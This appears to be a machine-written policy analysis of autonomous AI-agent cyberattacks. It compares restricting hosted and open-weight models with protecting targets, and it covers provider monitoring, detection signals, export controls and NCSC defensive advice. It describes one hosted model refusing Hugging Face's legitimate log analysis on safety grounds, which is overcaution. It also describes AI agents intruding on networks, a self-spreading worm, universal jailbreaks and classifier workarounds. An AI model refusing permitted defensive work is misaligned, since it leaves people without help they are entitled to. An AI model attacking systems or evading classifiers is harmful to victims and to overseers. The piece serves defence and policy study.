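Attackers also target other people's self-hosted models, which have no provider to monitor their use. Sysdig saw someone use a model left open on the internet to power an automated attack tool that was apparently still in testing. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an attacker who set up an autonomous testing agent on a hijacked AI server and aimed it at a third party without the server owner's knowledge. Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in common AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to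 Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). Some of those attackers probably wanted computing power and others the passwords such servers hold.

An agent that looks for free models may connect to a decoy and send it everything it would send to a real one. Defenders can then see activity that they couldn't see if a careful attacker used a private GPU. Amazon's decoys received requests that contained ARTEX agents' working memory, including hundreds of named targets, though Amazon warned that the attackers hadn't necessarily breached all of them. Stealing access therefore saves an attacker money but gives up some of the privacy that makes self-hosting worrying.

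### What provider monitoring has caught and missed

Providers do not usually stop attacks in time, so losing their ability to monitor a model is less serious than it would otherwise be. Anthropic's monitoring did not keep GTG-1002 out of several organisations, or stop the attacker who used Claude Code against South Korean banks. Agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI was running them and had complete access to them.

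The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned don't show how good its monitoring is, because the number it missed is unknown. If Anthropic found 90% of the accounts that broke these rules, it missed about 90, but if it found only 30%, it missed more than 1,900. The total also doesn't distinguish accounts that Anthropic closed before a theft from those it closed afterward.

Providers sometimes act before an attack begins. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that a Chinese-linked espionage group used Google's Gemini to design an automated attack framework. Google disabled the associated accounts and other assets while the group was still trying to build it. No target could have detected the framework at that stage, because the group had not yet used it against anyone. When an attacker plans with a self-hosted model, there is no provider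 to catch the attack this early.

The added risk from losing the provider's monitoring therefore depends on how good the target's own monitoring is. Suppose a provider stops 30% of attacks and a firm's own team stops 40% of those that remain. Then 42% of attacks get through with a hosted model and 60% with a self-hosted one. The share rises from 70% to 100% for a firm with no monitoring, but only from 7% to 10% for a firm that stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. The increase is largest for poorly monitored firms, which may never have known that a provider was protecting them.

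### Evidence that remains with defenders

Some signs of an attack do not depend on where the model runs. Today's attack frameworks, which favour speed over stealth, leave recognisable identifiers and traces in their code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google has written detection rules for ARTEX based on its behaviour and the volume of its activity. Sally Vincent of the security company Exabeam says that unfamiliar tools, unusual access to data and changes in activity levels can expose an intruder who has valid credentials.

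The timing of an attacker's actions can suggest that the attacker is an AI agent. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* describes an intruder that carried out 94 actions on one of Amazon's decoys in 12.7 minutes, an average of one about every eight seconds. About a quarter of the actions came within half a second of the previous one, and the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed strategy. Amazon reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the decoy's unfamiliar tools and that a fixed script couldn't have used them, so it judged with moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent.

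A small model on one GPU might not work at that pace, so a defender who looks only for activity at machine speed could overlook a worm like Guan and colleagues'. That worm left other signs, such as regular connections between infected machines, newly added login keys and the same credentials used on one machine after another. Its makers caution that a criminal's version could leave fewer signs.

Mistakes in an intruder's code can also suggest that a language model wrote it. In November 2025 an intruder took administrator rights in a company's Amazon cloud account in about eight minutes and used 19 different identities. According to @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026), the intruder's code referred to account numbers and a code repository that didn't exist, which Sysdig took as signs that a language model had invented them. One session had Claude's name in its label, which is weaker evidence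 because anyone can choose a label. The company had not turned on logging of its model use, so it had no record of what the intruder had asked the models to do, although the launch of a large GPU server was still visible.

Stealthier tools will leave fewer of these traces. Google expects stealth to increase, and in November it predicted sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. Better models will also invent account numbers and write recognisable code less often. Evidence that follows from the attacker's goal should remain useful for longer. To steal the customer database, an agent has to use an account that can read it, reach the machine that holds it and move the data somewhere else. A defender who knows which accounts and machines normally do those things can look for exceptions, whichever model is responsible.

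Detecting an attack doesn't always reveal who is behind it. In the cloud intrusion that Google investigated in the second quarter of 2026, the agents collected other organisations' credentials from inside the victim's account. Those organisations would have seen connections from the addresses of the first victim, a legitimate company. The next piece of evidence was in that company's records, so tracing the attacker required the victims to share information.

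Self-hosting also changes who keeps the record of an attack. After GTG-1002's campaign, Anthropic could use its own logs to reconstruct much of what the agent did and notify the organisations affected. If the model had run on a private machine, investigators would have depended on the victims' logs unless they could find or seize that machine. In such a case, a firm that deletes its logs after a week might delete the only record of the attack.

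## Choosing between restricting models and protecting targets

Governments and AI companies can try to keep capable models away from attackers, while network owners can try to make attacks fail whichever model runs them. Restricting a model lets one provider's decision protect thousands of possible victims, including those without the money or time to protect themselves. But most restrictions need someone between the attacker and the model, and there is no one there when attackers host the model themselves.

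### Restrictions on hosted models

Developers train most hosted models to refuse harmful requests, though some models refuse far more than others. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

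Providers add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. When researchers at Amazon found a way around them, Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

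These barriers can be bypassed. The Next Web reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (methods that unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A provider that learns of such a method can at least block it for every user at once.

Account bans make an imperfect classifier much more useful. Suppose a classifier has an independent 99% chance of blocking each harmful request. An attacker who can send 100 requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the provider closes the account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to about 10%. The attacker can then open or steal another account, so a ban delays the attacker and adds expense but doesn't end the attempt.

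Vetted access reserves the most capable version of a model for customers the provider has checked. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to selected partners for defensive work. OpenAI has a similar programme, which Brockman says is meant to give defenders an advantage over attackers. However, a small hospital may wait a long time for approval, and a thief who breaks into an approved customer's account gets that customer's access.

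### Withdrawing a model

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the suspension at 18 days.

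It is doubtful that this made anyone safer. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the shutdown took almost nothing away from attackers but left defenders without a strong tool for more than two weeks. Anthropic was defending its own product, though, and it says the government's letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders can't weigh both sides. The episode does show that a government can have a hosted model switched off worldwide almost immediately.

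Nobody could withdraw GLM-5.2 from use. If 100,000 people had downloaded it and 99.9% of them obeyed an order to delete it, 100 copies would remain, and any of them could be copied again. AISI says that once a model is released, the developer's options for controlling it are "lost permanently".

### The case for open weights

The suspension is also a fair argument for open models. A company that had built its security work on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight because of a dispute it had no part in. AISI lists dependability among the benefits of open weights, since a provider can't change or retire a model that users hold themselves. Users can also keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and pay only for computing power. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is impossible without the weights.

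Hugging Face's response to its breach in July is the best-known example of a defender needing an open model. The company tried to analyse the attack logs with a commercially hosted model, which refused on safety grounds. It then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it didn't have to send stolen credentials and other sensitive records to an outside provider. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), a letter by the prominent open-model advocate Andrew Ng, concludes that such models make defence easier and therefore increase safety.

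Vetted access could partly solve the refusal problem. Brockman advises organisations to get approval for a less restricted model before they need it for an investigation. But Hugging Face would still have had to send its logs to an approved hosted model, so the privacy argument still applies. And an organisation that hasn't applied in advance may be refused during an attack.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos is right about hospitals, and Delangue's argument works best for organisations like Hugging Face, which have engineers who can set up a large model on private servers during an emergency.

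In reply to the case for openness, AISI argues that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The benefits of openness are real, but a developer can postpone them. If a release is delayed by two months and the model turns out to be safe, users lose two months of access, whereas the developer can't undo the harm from releasing a dangerous model two months too early.

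How much risk a new model release adds depends on what attackers can already download. Withholding a model no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would achieve little. Releasing the first downloadable model that could do what GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy would add much more risk, so debate about restricting models should focus on that release.

### Who decides whether to publish

In the United States, developers decide whether to restrict their models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the government's voluntary review of advanced models would leave out open ones. The exemption is odd because a problem found after release can still be fixed in a hosted model, but not in copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

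There is strong support for leaving open models unrestricted. An industry letter of 24 July urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, and according to Microsoft, more than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August (EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026)). On 24 November a White House official affirmed the administration's "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

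Both sides of the debate over open models have money at stake. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is among the most vocal supporters of open models, which widen the market for his company's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue from models that customers can't download. Anthropic declined to sign Huang's letter to the government, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that capable open models could help people make biological weapons.

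The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Because the evaluation would come before release, its findings could still affect the decision to publish, but the schedule could put pressure on evaluators to pass a doubtful model.

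Compulsory licensing in the United States might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

China has proposed the more direct restriction. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would require a licence to export the weights of advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would fall under the rule if it met any one of three conditions:

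- its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as overall performance, specialised ability or use

The ministry cited the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, but ChinaTalk judges that the controls on leading models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the restrictions would not cover access through websites and programming interfaces. The Chinese draft therefore restricts weights but not hosted services. The American approach is the reverse, since the June order restricted a hosted service and the review does not cover open weights. The Chinese choice makes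 more sense for preventing misuse by attackers, because hosted services still have other safeguards.

The draft may still do little about the models that matter here. It doesn't cover weights that are already public, and the government promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish before the rule becomes final. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, and only four, including Kimi K3, exceeded 2 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3 is far smaller, and a single-GPU model has perhaps a hundredth of the threshold's parameters. Only the top-ten test could catch models of that size, and nobody has said which rankings would count.

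### What still works after publication

If a developer removes material on breaking into computers before training, that protection would, in principle, remain when others copy the model's weights, because users can't simply restore the missing knowledge. AISI mentions training among several methods that could reduce the risk of open models, especially in combination, but says none guarantees safety.

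This would probably slow a determined attacker more than stop one. A harness can supply missing knowledge, as it did for the worm built by Guan and colleagues. Attackers can also train a model further. The NCSC has seen Russian attackers adapt and retrain open models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Guan and colleagues cite an experiment in which about eight hours on one data-centre GPU raised the performance of a 32-billion-parameter model by more than 40%. In addition, much of a model's hacking ability is ordinary programming ability, which no developer wants to remove.

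Cloud companies could check customers who rent enough hardware to run a large model, as banks check customers who move large sums. These checks would cover an attacker who runs Kimi K3 on rented machines, but would miss one who uses a stolen cloud account that has already passed them. They would also do little to stop an attacker who runs a model on a single privately owned GPU.

Export controls can cut foreigners off from a hosted model, as in June, or delay the publication of new weights, but they can't recall weights that have already been published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that the controls still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware for the largest models is a plausible chokepoint.

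| Restriction | Hosted model | Large self-hosted model | Single-GPU model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Block many requests, and the provider can repair gaps | The user can remove them | The user can remove them |
| Account bans | Work until the attacker gets another account | No effect | No effect |
| Vetted access | Works | Only before publication | Only before publication |
| Withdrawal | Works within hours or days | Impossible | Impossible |
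| Decision not to publish weights | Keeps the other restrictions in force | Works for that developer's model only | Works for that developer's model only |
| Safer training data | An extra layer | Slows attackers, who can retrain the model | Slows attackers, who can also rely on a harness |
| Checks by cloud companies | Reach only a rented server for the harness | Work if the attacker rents the hardware honestly | Almost no effect |
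| Export controls | Can cut off access | Can delay new releases | Size thresholds miss it |

The middle column assumes that the attacker runs the model instead of using it through a hosting company.

### Protection that works against any model

Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls by AI providers would be "structurally irrelevant" to stopping their worm. They are right about the worm, but many attackers in the known cases used hosted models, so a restriction that stops some of them is worth having.

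A policy official with a fixed budget has to compare restricting models with protecting targets. In an invented example, 1,000 organisations are attacked, half of them with hosted models. A better classifier that stops 30% of the hosted attacks prevents 150. If half of those blocked attackers then succeed with a self-hosted model, it prevents only 75. Spending the same money to protect 100 of the organisations would prevent 80 attacks if it stopped 80% of those aimed at them. The comparison depends on how many blocked attackers switch models, which is unknown. As open models improve, more of them will be able to switch.

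A security lead can only protect targets, because one company can't restrict anyone else's models. The NCSC's December 2026 advice, which followed the Zero Energy results, is therefore entirely about doing that. The table sorts the main recommendations from the agency's Peter Haigh, as listed by Infosecurity Magazine, by the stage of the attack they interrupt. It also includes separating networks, which Guan and colleagues recommend.

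| Measure | Stage it interrupts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Taking services off the internet | First access | Phishing, stolen passwords |
| Fixing flaws within hours | First access, gaining privileges | Unknown flaws, careless configuration |
| Passkeys (login keys on a device that replace passwords) | First access, lateral movement | Flaws in software |
| Protected administrator accounts | Gaining privileges, lateral movement | Data that ordinary accounts can read |
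| Separated networks | Exploring, lateral movement | Machines in the same section |
| Rapid detection and isolation | Every stage after the foothold | Attacks that finish before anyone responds |
| Tested backups | Sabotage, ransom demands | Theft of data |

Removing an unneeded service from the internet is usually the cheapest of these measures, and it works by preventing an agent from reaching the service. Haigh also advises organisations to know which systems they have connected and who owns each one, because a server that nobody knows about won't get patched. He recommends taking old systems offline if their owners can't scan, patch or monitor them.

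The value of patching within hours depends on how soon attackers arrive. Suppose an exposed server with a newly published flaw has a 5% chance of being attacked each day. Patching after 30 days leaves a 79% chance that an attack comes first. That chance falls to 10% if the server is patched after two days, and to about 1% after six hours. Guan and colleagues expect a worm like theirs to use new flaws within hours of publication, which would raise the daily chance of attack.

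Some owners can't patch at that speed. A hospital may have to stop treating patients to restart a machine. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* recommends compensating controls in such cases, meaning other protections that make the flaw harder to reach. The hospital could let an old scanner accept connections from only one other machine.

Dividing a network into sections limits how many machines an intruder can easily reach from each one it takes over. Guan and colleagues' worm could reach all 33 machines on its network from any of them, and it took over about 23. Suppose the owner had divided the machines into three sections of 11, and the worm had a 20% chance of getting from the first section into each of the other two. If it still took over 70% of the machines in every section it entered, it would take over about 11 machines on average. Guan and colleagues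 also recommend checking every access request afresh, even from inside the network, and installing less software on each machine.

Administrator accounts deserve a disproportionate share of protection because a single one can give an attacker access to every section of the network at once. On Zero Energy, the agents' only objective was to obtain an administrator's password hash.

Once defenders detect an attack, they have to isolate the affected systems before the agent finishes. Haigh asks organisations to make sure they can cut off compromised systems while keeping critical services running. A team that has never practised this may hesitate for fear of causing an outage itself.

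Backups are the last defense in the chain and can still work after the others have failed. They let a company recover encrypted files without paying the attacker, provided that someone has tested restoring from them and that the attacker can't reach them. They don't help customers whose stolen data is already for sale.

Under the product rule, several modest protections can together greatly reduce an agent's chance of completing an attack. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of gaining first access, 60% of gaining privileges, 60% of reaching the database and 90% of getting the data out. It completes 6.5% of attacks. If the owner halves each of the first three chances, the agent completes 0.8%, an eighth as many. This calculation would overstate the benefit if one mistake, such as a shared administrator password, defeated all three protections at once.

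Haigh acknowledges that none of his advice is new, but it still covers most of the present danger because most successful attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. In Zero Energy, agents got past many recommended controls on a network where nobody responded to alerts. That is a good reason not to rely on the advice completely, and to put detection and isolation ahead of adding another barrier.

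### Automated defence

Agents can search for weaknesses continuously, so a system's owner can use them to search before attackers do. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes how the company built its "Defense Factory" to do this. Agents list the company's systems, search them for flaws and try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy. They then find the responsible team, write a fix and test it. People review the important changes, and a separate check confirms that the fix works on the running system.

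OpenAI started with more than 250 people working across more than 100 service areas, and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Of the findings, 37% were duplicates, and the agents could reproduce only 19.5% while the software was running. After that check, the false-positive rate was 0.81%, and OpenAI later reversed 0.53% of the fixes.

OpenAI measured all this itself, and on the same page it invites readers to apply for its security models and install its security software. It doesn't report how many serious flaws the agents missed, which is what an attacker would care about. The less flattering figures are still useful. If four findings in five can't be reproduced, a scanning agent will mostly create extra work for the engineers at an organisation that has no way to test its reports. OpenAI also found that merging a fix into the code didn't guarantee that it had reached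 every machine, so a security lead should count a flaw as closed only after checking the live system.

Few companies can assign 250 people to this. At the other extreme, Brockman had a publicly available model examine his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them within roughly an hour, though he thinks many probably weren't exploitable on their own. He recommends OpenAI's tools but notes that they have many competitors. An ordinary firm has more to break than a personal website and far fewer engineers than OpenAI.

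Finding flaws before release is safer to automate than responding to an attack, because a false alarm before release wastes an engineer's time but doesn't stop a service. The NCSC has published a framework for estimating the risk of defensive actions, so that organisations can automate the least risky ones first. According to ITPro, the least risky actions often involve advising a person instead of changing a system. The agency's Dave Chismon wants more research on how to prove that an action is low-risk, and warns organisations not to wait for automated defence to protect them.

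Governments can share some of the cost. ITPro reports that the British government has announced £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national system of automated defence, and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In its open letter, OpenAI asks governments to pay first for essential services that lack staff or money. That order seems right because these services will lose most as open models catch up.

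### How long defenders have to prepare

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders can see what the best closed models do, and some can use them, before attackers can download anything similar.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI's July comparison suggests, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would appear between early January and early April 2027. With the lag of six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025, it would appear between early March and early July. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, three months after the first closed model did, and a three-month lag would mean early December 2026.

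Much of this time had passed before most defenders knew it was limited. AISI published the Zero Energy results in December. An organisation that began preparing then had less than four months left under the July estimate, and perhaps only a few weeks.

As AISI warned, the past lag doesn't predict the next one. The next lag could be longer because the largest Chinese training runs have used only about a fifth of the computing power in the proposed threshold, according to ChinaTalk, and licensing could delay publication even if Chinese developers build an equally capable model. The lag could also be shorter if developers hurry to publish before the rule takes effect. An equally capable model that runs on a single GPU would probably come later still, but nobody has measured that lag.

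The estimate is therefore more useful for deciding the order of work than for setting a deadline. Dividing a network into sections might take six months, so a company that started in December 2026 would finish in June 2027, after the four-to-seven-month window had ended. Within weeks, the company could take forgotten services off the internet, protect its administrator accounts and test restoring a backup, so it should do these first while the longer project runs.
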